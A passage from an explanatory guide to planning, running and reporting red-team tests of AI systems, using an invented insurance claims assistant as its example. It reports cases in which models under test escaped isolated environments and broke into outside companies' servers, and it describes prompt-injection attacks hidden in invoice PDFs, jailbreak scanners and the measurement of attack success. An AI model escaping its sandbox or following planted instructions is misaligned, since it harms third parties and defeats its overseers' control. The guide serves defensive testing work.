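A connection test would not have helped UK AISI, because the connection was meant to be open. The institute had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Such permissions should expire on a set date or when the model changes, so that someone has to justify them again.

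Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The rules therefore have to name the person who checks the isolation, because otherwise each side can assume the other has done it.

Meta and Google disclosed similar cases, and both involved Irregular. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company, adding to worries* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests for giving its model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May but retrieved no information. Because Irregular ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, the three disclosures are weaker evidence of an industry-wide habit than they first appear. They still give good reason to require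 an outside tester to warn all its clients promptly when it finds a fault in a test environment.

The experiments in Anthropic's September assessment give mixed support to its July view that a prompt with an explicit scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated exercise resembling the incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

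A closed connection is therefore the more important safeguard, but it can fail too. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which a check of the settings would not have revealed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before every evaluation, testers should verify the isolation and have the model try to break out under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another route. A monitor should follow each run live and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

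The company also wants boundaries worded as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If a description turns out to be false, the model has to interpret the discrepancy, and Mythos 5 did so by concluding that the internet was part of the simulation. An instruction still applies if the connection is open.

The insurer's testers need the same precautions if they use a model to write and send doctored invoices. The model's prompt should list the only addresses it may email, and the mail server should block messages to any others.

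### Illegal content, personal data and testers' welfare

The rules should ban any prompt that seeks sexual images of children, unless the law exempts authorised testers and a lawyer has confirmed before the test that the exemption covers this team and this work. In many countries it is a crime to create or possess such images, often including those made by AI. The client's permission doesn't change that, and a testing purpose may be no defence. If such an image appears anyway, the tester should stop and call the lawyer without taking a screenshot, because the copy could be a further offence.

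Dangerous information is often legal to hold but unsafe to spread. A team can test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison without obtaining a working recipe. It can cut the answer off once the model has clearly begun to comply, or ask about a harmless substance that takes similar steps to make. If a test needs complete answers, specialists should run it and store the output separately from the main report. The insurer's team has no reason to ask for such information and can ban these requests.

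Real personal data can turn up even in a test built on fictitious records, for example if a handling note quotes an actual customer's letter. The tester should record where and when it appeared, make no copy, and tell the insurer's data protection officer at once, because under EU and UK law the insurer may have 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach. Scarfone and colleagues advise the legal department to address privacy problems before testing begins, since captured data may belong to employees or other organisations.

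Some testers spend hours reading or viewing disturbing material. The claims test involves little of it, but a team that probes a public chatbot for violent or sexual output needs the right to refuse a topic, limits on daily exposure, images blurred by default and access to counselling. The exposure limits also protect the results, because a tester who has read a hundred abusive replies may judge the next one differently.

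### Stopping and cleaning up

Any tester should be able to stop the test, but only a named manager should be able to restart it. The 2008 template calls for halting criteria, a contact list that people can use in a hurry and a procedure for resuming. The parties should also agree on what to do if testers find traces of a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues note that in many cases only testing on the affected systems has to stop.

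Stop conditions work only if someone is monitoring the test. UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no monitor dedicated to the evaluation. Anthropic discovered its January incident only in August. Teams also cannot rely on affected organisations to report problems. The cases Anthropic disclosed in July affected three organisations, and the two it had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

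An agent also needs a way to end its own task and report why. The Opus 4.6 case suggests what can happen without one.

Testers should report some findings before the final report. If the invoice attack works on the test copy, it probably works on the live assistant too, so the testers should phone the insurer the same day. Scarfone and colleagues also call for immediate notice of critical vulnerabilities.

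Clean-up starts between runs. At UK AISI, one agent left behind accounts and public instructions, which later agents found and used. Such leftovers spread the damage. They also spoil the measurements, because later agents have help that earlier ones lacked. After each series of attacks, the claims team should restore the mailbox, case notes and policy library, and rebuild the search index, which may keep text from deleted documents. UK AISI also had to clean up outside its own systems. It worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

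After the engagement ends, the testers' copies of the logs are a risk because they could show someone how to steal from the insurer's customers. Some organisations bar outside testers from all test data once the final report is delivered. However, someone may still need the original logs after the supplier has withdrawn the model. The insurer can meet both needs by keeping the logs itself, encrypted and with restricted access, while the testers erase their copies.

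### Deviations

A deviation is any departure from the signed rules, whether or not it caused harm. For each deviation, the report should give the time, the rule broken, what happened, who approved the restart and which results the deviation affected.

Suppose that on 14 October a faulty script sends the claims assistant 260 emails, when the agreed limit is 200 a day. The test mailbox slows down, and 31 attempts get no response. These are not failed attacks, so the team should exclude them from the results and repeat them the next day. The report should explain the incident and the repeated tests, even though nobody is hurt.

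Even if the claims team found no deviations, it should state how it looked for them, for example by comparing every address in the mail log with the permitted list. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until July that the connection was open, so a list drawn up in June would have wrongly shown no deviations.

The record should also separate what happened from why it happened. Anthropic later had to correct its explanation of its incidents, but not its record of the prompts and the open connection. In July, it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models treated the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude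 believed based on Claude's own statements.

### A rules sheet for the claims assistant

The full rules may run to many pages, so testers also need a short version to keep beside them while they work. All entries below are invented.

| Rule | Agreed entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | Signed on 28 September 2026 by the insurer's head of claims and head of security, and by the test leader |
| Outside consent | Letters from the model supplier, cloud host and email service, attached |
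| Period | 5 to 23 October 2026, weekdays, 8 am to 6 pm |
| Environment | Test copy only, with its own account at the model supplier |
| Accounts and data | One account per tester; 200 fictitious claim records; no real customer data |
| Allowed | Email the test mailbox; call the lookup and email tools directly; add documents to the test library; alter case notes through one staff account |
| Prohibited | Messages to any address not on the permitted list; payments; publication; contact with customers or claims handlers; attacks on suppliers' servers; requests for illegal or dangerous content |
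| Limits | 200 emails and £50 in model charges a day |
| Isolation check | Each morning, a tester tries to open an outside website from the test copy and to email an unlisted address; both attempts must fail, and a second tester signs the log |
| Attacking software | Its prompt contains the permitted addresses and the instruction "Do not contact any other system"; it can end its own task |
| Stop at once if | A message leaves the permitted list; real personal data or illegal content appears; the live service slows down; anyone finds signs of a real intruder |
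| Contacts | Insurer's duty security manager and deputy; data protection officer; lawyer; supplier's security desk |
| Restart | Only the insurer's head of security, in writing |
| Urgent findings | By phone to the duty security manager, the same day |
| Clean-up | Restore the test copy after each series of attacks; by 30 October, close all test accounts and erase the testers' copies; the insurer keeps the logs |
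| Deviations | Log within the hour; list every one in the report |

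## How should the report describe the way testing was done?

The methodology section explains what the testers did within the limits set by the rules of engagement. Whoever retests the assistant after the insurer repairs it will need that explanation, because they may never have met the first team.

### The eight OWASP phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an engagement into eight phases, each of which can involve any of the four layers in OWASP's earlier guide (2025). The final version, dated 20 October 2026, followed a draft for public comment. The invented team began work on 5 October, so it could only have planned its test from the draft, and its report should name the draft as the version used. NeuralTrust describes what happens in each phase.

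In planning and scoping, the team sets its objectives, brings together people with the right skills and agrees on the rules. This phase produces the scope table, the rules sheet and a short note on who the testers were.

Reconnaissance and fingerprinting means studying the target's design, behaviour and defences. Fingerprinting is working out what is inside a system from how it behaves, such as inferring the model family from how the assistant refuses unsafe requests. The insurer told its testers which model it uses, so they could skip fingerprinting, but it may still be worth an afternoon because it shows how much an outsider could learn by email. The record should separate what the insurer disclosed from what the testers worked out themselves.

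In surface mapping, the testers map every point where someone can reach or influence the system. They include the flow of data, the defences and the trust boundaries, where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. In the claims assistant, the most important boundary is between the mail reader and the model, where a stranger's text joins the insurer's instructions. The testers then compare the map with published threat catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS, and turn it into a list of attacks to try. The report should include the map and the list, with a reason for each attack.

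In the exploitation phase, testers carry out attacks such as prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that make a model drop its safety rules), poisoning of training data or document stores, and attacks hidden in images, audio or generated code. They should log every attempt and record whether it was planned or devised during testing. The Japan AI Safety Institute regards prepared attacks as only a starting point and expects testers to change course when they discover something. That is sensible, but if the log doesn't distinguish planned attacks from improvised ones, a team could write its plan afterwards to match whatever it had time to do.

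In persistence and escalation, the testers check whether an attack's effects outlast the session, for instance because it altered an agent's memory. They also try to make the system do things it should not be allowed to do. The claims team might send an ordinary email some time after a doctored invoice to see whether the invoice's instruction still has any effect. It has to do this before restoring the test copy for the next run, since that would erase the evidence. The record should state what the testers checked and how long they waited.

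Post-exploitation and impact establishes what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread. The rules required the claims team to stop after one file, so its report has to distinguish what the testers took from what they infer. They took one fictitious record. Their direct tests of the lookup tool showed that it would return any of the other 199, which supports a broader conclusion about the damage, but only by inference.

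During evaluation and reporting, the team turns the log into scores and explains them to executives, engineers and compliance staff. The record for this stage consists of the success criterion, the date the team set it and the name of the judge.

During post-engagement and remediation, each confirmed attack is paired with a way to detect it. For the claims assistant, the security team could set an alert for any email that sends claim details to an address missing from the customer's record. Engineers also add the attacks to the automatic tests that run whenever they change the software. The report should list these saved attacks and who keeps them.

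### The Japanese procedure

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide divides red teaming into three processes with 15 steps: planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5), the attacks (steps 6 to 10), and reporting and improvement (steps 11 to 15). The institute's companion document, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), draws on a trial of the procedure on a system that uses RAG. It comes with three sample deliverables in Japanese: a spreadsheet of scenarios and results, and two slide presentations, one of the red team's results and one of the final report.

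The match between the two procedures is approximate, because some Japanese steps contain work that OWASP spreads over several phases.

| OWASP phase | Closest Japanese steps | Record in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | 1–5: proposal, budget, plan, environment, emergency contacts | Target, scope, rules, testers' skills |
| 2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | 3 and 6: study of the system | What the insurer disclosed; what testers worked out |
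| 3. Surface mapping | 6 and 7: risk scenarios and attack scenarios | Map of entry points; planned attacks with reasons |
| 4. Exploitation | 8 and 9: attacks and record keeping | Procedure for each attack; log of all attempts |
| 5. Persistence and escalation | No separate step | Later checks, waiting times, any extra access gained |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | 8 and 11: effects on the whole system; analysis | Data obtained; further damage inferred |
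| 7. Evaluation and reporting | 11–13: analysis, results report, final report | Success criterion, judge, results |
| 8. Post-engagement and remediation | 10, 14 and 15: restoring the system, improvement plan, follow-up | Repairs, saved attacks, detection rules |

The biggest difference is how the team chooses its attacks. OWASP's testers start from a map of the system. The Japanese procedure starts from risk scenarios, which describe where a threat could arise and what harm would follow. People from the business help write them. In the sample spreadsheet, the attack planners and technical staff describe the weakness, the attack and what an attacker would need. The system's managers, the risk department and experts in the field add the consequences for the business and its users.

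The team then scores each scenario from 1 to 3 for feasibility and for impact, and adds the two numbers. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 2 is low. The invoice attack would get 3 for feasibility because it requires no special knowledge and uses common tools, and 3 for impact because it leaks confidential information directly. These scores help the team choose what to test. They are estimates made before anyone has attacked the system, so they can't replace the severity rating of a finding.

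The institute's example lists seven scenarios for an internal company chatbot. The table marks six for testing and postpones one, in which staff use the chatbot to read documents they have no right to see. Its impact was rated high but its feasibility low, because that environment did not manage access rights. A reader might well disagree with that decision, and can do so because the spreadsheet records it. A report that described only the six tests would have hidden it.

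The Japanese guide also breaks each attack scenario into three stages. The attacker must get past the input checks or plant something in a source the model reads, then obtain a harmful output from the model, then get that output past any later checks so that it does damage. For the invoice, the testers would record whether the hidden text passed the filter, whether the model requested the other customer's record, and whether the system sent the email. Recording these results takes little extra work and shows where each failed attempt stopped.

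OWASP's main addition is the persistence phase. An agent that reads shared documents needs this phase because one altered page can affect every later customer, though a chatbot that keeps nothing from past conversations and reads only the user's question may have little need for it. The claims team could reasonably use the Japanese spreadsheet to justify its choice of attacks and add a column for lasting effects.

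Other process guides do not add a stage. The AI Exchange, another OWASP project, has eight steps, from setting objectives to validating fixes. For agents, it keeps the same steps but widens the range of things to attack. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, which builds on the alliance's guide to red teaming agents, divides the work into preparing, executing and reporting attacks. It focuses on the threats that matter most for agents, such as poisoned memory, misuse of tools, manipulated goals and attacks that involve several agents. ISO/IEC's specification on red teaming is still in development, so teams can't follow it yet. The choice of guide therefore matters less than stating which one the team used and where the team departed from it.

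### Manual, automated and AI-driven attacks

Testers can write attacks by hand, run a program that sends stored attacks, or have an AI model write attacks. Most large tests combine these approaches, and each approach needs different records.

| Item | Manual | Automated | AI-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Testers' skills and hours | Tool, version and settings | Model version, settings and hours of human help |
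| Starting material | Instructions to testers; example attacks | Name, version and size of the attack set; items left out | Full instructions, strategy and example attacks |
| Turns | Most messages allowed in one conversation | The same, if the tool holds conversations | The same, plus revisions allowed between conversations |
| Budget | Time for each goal | Attempts for each attack | Attempts, running time and cost |
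| Stopping rule | When testers move to another goal | When a series ends | When the model must give up; who can end the run |
| Logs | Copy of all messages; notes; screenshots | Every log the tool can produce | Prompts, replies, drafts and tool use |

Tests run with automated tools are the easiest to repeat. One current tool is garak, an open-source scanner developed by the chip maker NVIDIA and described in *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026). Readers learn little about a test from the scanner's name alone, because two teams can run different versions or choose different attacks from the same collection.

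The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that scanner results include many false positives, which are failed attacks that the tool counts as successful, and advises experts to check flagged results by hand. The report should therefore give both the number of replies the scanner flagged and the number the testers confirmed. If a scanner flags 60 replies and the testers confirm 9, a reader who sees only the 60 will greatly overestimate how often the attacks succeeded. The testers should also read a sample of the replies that the scanner passed as safe, because checking only the flagged ones won't reveal successful attacks that the scanner missed.

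The institute's procedure uses the approaches in a set order. Testers first try a broad range of known attacks on single prompts, often with a scanner, to learn which classes work. They then start from the harm they want to cause and work backwards to design attacks for this particular system. Finally, they run those attacks against the whole system and adjust them based on its responses. The report should keep the results of the initial known attacks separate from those of the attacks designed for this system.

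Even a capable tool covers only part of the testing. The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for automating attacks, was strong in long adversarial conversations, scoring and logging, but limited in tracking an agent's state and analysing behaviour over long periods. If a claims team wrote only "we used PyRIT", readers wouldn't know whether anyone checked what effect an altered policy document had the following day.

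Manual testers can react to each reply as a real attacker would, but their results depend on their skill. Keeping complete records also takes discipline, because people tend to write down the attack that worked and forget the failed attempts before it. To prevent this, the Japanese guide recommends a proxy, a program that sits between the testers and the target and copies everything the testers send. After a successful attack, the testers should also take screenshots of the output and of anything that shows the extent of the damage.

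For an agent, the proxy would show the invoice going in, but the team also needs the logs of the mail reader, the filter, the lookup tool and the email tool. Giving each attempt a number that appears in all of these logs lets an engineer follow one invoice from the mailbox to the outgoing email. Without that number, someone has to match entries by timestamp, which becomes unreliable when several attempts run at once.

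AI-driven testing needs the fullest description because people can influence it in ways the results don't show. The tester gives the attacking model a goal and a strategy, and the model writes the attacks. According to the Japanese guide, this can uncover attack routes that experts had not considered, but the instructions need a fair amount of tuning. That tuning is part of the method, so the report should include the final instructions and the number of earlier versions the team tried.

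OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live cybersecurity targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attack required, but neither eliminated it. A report that describes its attacker as "autonomous" should therefore state how many hours people spent setting it up, getting it unstuck and checking its results.

In the same comparison, autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. Because 500 attempts may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas, the report should count distinct attacks as well as attempts. Even if the insurer's monitoring catches a noisy agent, it may miss a careful person. The team should also count separately the times the attacking model refused to write an attack, because the target was not tested in those cases.

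### Budgets and stopping rules

The attacker's budget is the number of attempts, the number of turns (a message and its reply), the time and the money that the testers allow for one goal. It can change the result more than the choice of tool does. Suppose a doctored invoice works one time in ten, and the attempts are independent. A tester with five attempts has a 41% chance of at least one success, and a tester with twenty has an 88% chance. The two testers could truthfully give opposite answers about whether they "broke" the assistant.

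The team should set the stopping rule before testing begins. If testers stop when they run out of ideas, the result depends on their patience, and a team that always stops after a success will produce different figures from one that completes a fixed series. The testers should log whether each series ended because they completed it, used up the budget, hit a technical fault or reached a stop condition in the rules of engagement.

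Teams also need to separate developing an attack from measuring it. While they search for a wording that works, they discard the failures and refine the successes. If they then calculate a success rate from those same attempts, the figure reflects the search as much as the assistant's weakness. The simplest solution is to fix the wording of the final attacks and calculate the rate from a new series of attempts. The report should still describe the search, because its length suggests how hard a real attacker would have to work.

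### Two methods paragraphs for the claims assistant

The first invented paragraph resembles what many clients receive:

> We tested the claims assistant for three weeks using garak, PyRIT and manual techniques. Our experienced testers tried a wide range of prompt injections, including multi-turn attacks, in line with OWASP guidance. We stopped when further attempts produced no new results.

Nobody could repeat the test from this paragraph, even if every sentence in it is true. It names two tools but not their versions or the attacks they sent. "A wide range" could mean 15 attachments or 1,500. A reader can't tell whether the attacks went through the mailbox and the filter or straight into the model, and no one could apply the stopping rule in the last sentence a second time. The paragraph also doesn't define success.

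The second paragraph, also invented, covers only the attachment attacks. The target table already gives the versions of the model, prompt and filter.

> We tested whether an outsider could make the assistant email another customer's claim details. From 5 to 9 October, two testers and an attacking model (Model R, version dated 1 September 2026) developed hidden instructions on the test copy. The model could revise each instruction up to ten times, and a tester approved every attachment before sending it. On 9 October we chose five wordings and made no further changes. The success rates exclude all attempts from that week. We placed each wording as white text in three PDFs: a repair invoice, a medical letter and a solicitor's letter. We emailed each of the 15 attachments to the test mailbox ten times with the filter on (12 October) and ten times with it off (13 October), making 150 attempts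 in each condition. Each attempt was one email with no follow-up. We completed every series regardless of earlier successes and restored the mailbox after each attempt. On 16 October, with the filter on, we sent the same three PDFs without hidden text 50 times each to measure how often the assistant misdirects emails without an attack. An attempt succeeded if, within two minutes, one of our addresses received an email containing the invented name of another customer. A script searched all outgoing mail for those names, and a tester read every email it flagged. We repeated attempts that ended in a technical error and list them separately. The restricted appendix contains the attachments, Model R's instructions, our scripts and the numbered logs.

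Another team could repeat this test without contacting the first one. It could also object that two minutes may be too short if the live assistant sometimes answers more slowly, and that five wordings are few compared with what a determined attacker might try. The team would probably not get exactly the same number of leaks, since the model's answers vary, but it would know that it had run the same test.

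The paragraph gives the class of attack, and the exact wording is in the restricted appendix. Managers can follow what happened without receiving a working attack, and the engineers who repair the assistant can still get the files.

A team can check its description of the testing while the test copy of the system is still available. It gives the text and the appendix to a colleague who took no part in the testing and asks them to carry out one complete attempt, from attachment to verdict. Any question the colleague has to ask shows that a detail is missing from the report.

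## How should results be measured when the system's answers vary?

The claims test can produce a different number of leaks on each run, so the results section has to show how the team counted successes and how much the total could have varied by chance.

Suppose the team takes the most effective of its 15 attachments, a doctored repair invoice, and emails it to the test mailbox 200 times on 19 October with the filter on. In 12 cases, another customer's claim details reach the testers' address, so the attack success rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. The team needs these new attempts because the invoice probably did best of the 15 partly by luck. All figures for the claims assistant are invented.

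### What the rate counts

An attack success rate depends on what counts as one attempt, what counts as a success, who judges, and which attempts go into the denominator. Different choices would produce very different rates from the same day's log.

| Choice | The team's choice, which gives 6% | Another choice | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of attempt | One email | A batch of ten emails, successful if any of them causes a leak | 9 of 20, 45% |
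| Success criterion | Another customer's details reach the testers' address | The model looks up the other customer's record | 60 of 200, 30% |
| Judge | A script, plus a tester who reads every flagged email | A language model that sometimes raises false alarms | 15 of 200, 7.5% |
| Denominator | All 200 emails | Only the 60 attempts in which the model looked up the record | 12 of 60, 20% |

All these figures are correct except the language model's miscount. If a report gives only "a 30% success rate", the insurer could believe that 60 claim files leaked.

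Testers also need a rule for near misses, such as when the assistant looks up the right record but mistypes the attacker's address, so nothing arrives. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scored the same attacks on AI agents in two ways. The strict score required the exact outcome the attacker wanted, and the relaxed score also counted harmful tool calls with wrong or incomplete details. Relaxed scoring raised the success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points when the agents read text and up to 6.2 when they read images. The strict score suits an insurer that wants to know how often files leak, while engineers may prefer the relaxed one because it shows how often the model follows the instructions in the invoice.

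### How precise the rate is

Another 200 emails might easily produce 8 leaks or 17, even if nothing about the assistant changed. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If many teams repeated the test and each calculated its own interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For results that are either success or failure, the Wilson interval works well:

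> ( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 successes in 200 attempts, the formula gives (0.0696 ± 0.0343) ÷ 1.0192, or about 3.5% to 10.2%.

Many reports use a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.7% to 9.3%. It relies on an approximation that works poorly when there are few attempts or the success rate is close to zero. After 200 failures and no successes, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that in small tests such intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results, after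 comparing methods on synthetic and real evaluation data.

If all 200 attempts fail, the team can rule out only success rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At a true rate of 1.5%, the chance of seeing no leak in 200 independent attempts would be 0.985^200, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper bound. (The Wilson interval ends slightly higher, at 1.9%, because it allows for error in both directions.) To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a leak, which is its entire email allowance for the three weeks. Even then, the bound would apply only to the invoice it sent, and a different wording might work on the first try.

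The same calculation applies to the 150 clean PDFs that the team sent on 16 October to measure ordinary mistakes. If none of them caused a misdirected email, the rate of such mistakes is probably below 2%. At 2%, mistakes would cause about 4 leaks in 200 emails, so they are unlikely to explain all 12.

### Repeated attempts

If a criminal sends ten invoices and each has an independent 6% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%. With 50 invoices, it is about 95%.

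Independence means that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. The team came close to this by restoring the mailbox after each email. Outside the test, a claims handler might block the sender after the second strange invoice, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed. A criminal who reads the assistant's replies might instead improve the wording each time.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose the team had instead sent 20 different invoices ten times each, and two of them leaked a file in six of their ten attempts while the other 18 never worked. The overall rate would still be 6%, but a criminal who picked one of the 20 at random and sent it ten times would have only about a 10% chance of success, while one who had either of the two that worked would be almost certain to succeed. The interval of 3.5% to 10.2% would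 also be too narrow for invoices in general, because the team tried only 20 of them. A report should therefore give the results for each invoice as well as the total.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports such variation in tests of five malicious tasks on an agent running on the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The harder tasks evidently had a much lower chance per attempt than the average suggests.

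*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by estimating how the chance of success varies from one harmful request to another. The paper uses 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000. The average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The method assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

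The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. When Feng and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that makes random changes to the text did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. If the insurer's threat model includes a criminal who sends 20 emails, the report should give the success rate for 20 emails as well as for one.

### Errors by the judge

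Teams can easily judge whether a claim file has leaked, but deciding whether a reply about flood cover is misleading takes interpretation, and they often use a language model for that.

Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly clears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use both to correct the observed rate, with a formula first published in 1978:

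> true rate ≈ ( observed rate + specificity − 1 ) ÷ ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 )

Suppose a language model judge flags 12 of 200 replies as successful attacks, and has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The corrected success rate is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.88, or about 4.5%. About four of the 12 flags are false alarms, because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to roughly 190 failed attacks. The judge has also missed about one real success.

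The team can only estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of replies labelled by people, which adds uncertainty. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for this. If people label 50 real successes and 100 real failures, and the judge correctly classifies 45 of the successes and 98 of the failures, the interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 10%. With 1,000 labelled failures and the same specificity, it would run from about 1.4% to 9.7%. So when successes are rare, people's time is usually better spent labelling more failures.

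*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the judge is barely better than guessing. With 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, the correction's denominator is 0.1, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

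Some judges do perform that badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The study shows that judges are bad at separating real successes from false alarms among suspicious replies, but they may do better on all 200 replies in an ordinary test.

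Judges appear to do much better on attacks that make an agent take a specific action. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection in agents, checked 200 samples and found very close agreement between AI judges and people, with a kappa of 0.905. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Agreement was probably this high because the judge only had to decide whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, which leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether a response is "harmful". The claims team should define success by an action wherever it can.

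The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely the judge is to raise at least one false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50. An attack that generates many replies and stops at the first flag can therefore appear successful without obtaining anything harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

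A language model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times out of ten. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The fall disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the judge's randomness had caused it. The test used only about ten prompts, so the exact figures are rough. To remove this randomness, the team can simply set the judge's temperature to zero and record the setting. The team still needs human labels, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

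### Why rates from different tests are rarely comparable

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. If another insurer reports a 3% success rate for its own assistant, that figure alone doesn't show that its system is twice as safe. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, argues that such conclusions often have no basis. It likens them to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

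Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack obtained 392 replies to each harmful request and used the most promising one, while the second obtained only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers then sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best attack in a large published study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

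The choice of prompts also affects the success rate. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it breaks no reasonable rule but still raises the success rate. The researchers checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found only one whose answer would clearly violate it.

Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. The choice of judge can even reverse a real comparison. One attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests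 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% according to ChatGPT.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models to isolate the judge's effect on the success rate. The rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies, so the differences between judges came entirely from the other 112. One judge made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2, while another made it look more vulnerable. The second judge counted many of Llama 3's refusals as successful attacks, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. A human reader found similar success rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%, but only one person labelled the replies.

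Even the cutoff can change the result. Using a judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. They advise teams to report the judge's instructions, model version and cutoff, to check the judge against a small set of human labels, and to consider using a second judge when comparing systems. A second judge can't replace the human labels, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases in which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

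The insurer can compare two versions of its own assistant more reliably, because it can use the same attachments, number of attempts and success criterion for both, and check the judge's errors on each version separately.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A team that sends the same attachments to both versions is using fixed attacks, written in advance. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences. For most of the defences, the reported attack success rate had originally been near zero. The adapted attacks raised it above 90% for most of them.

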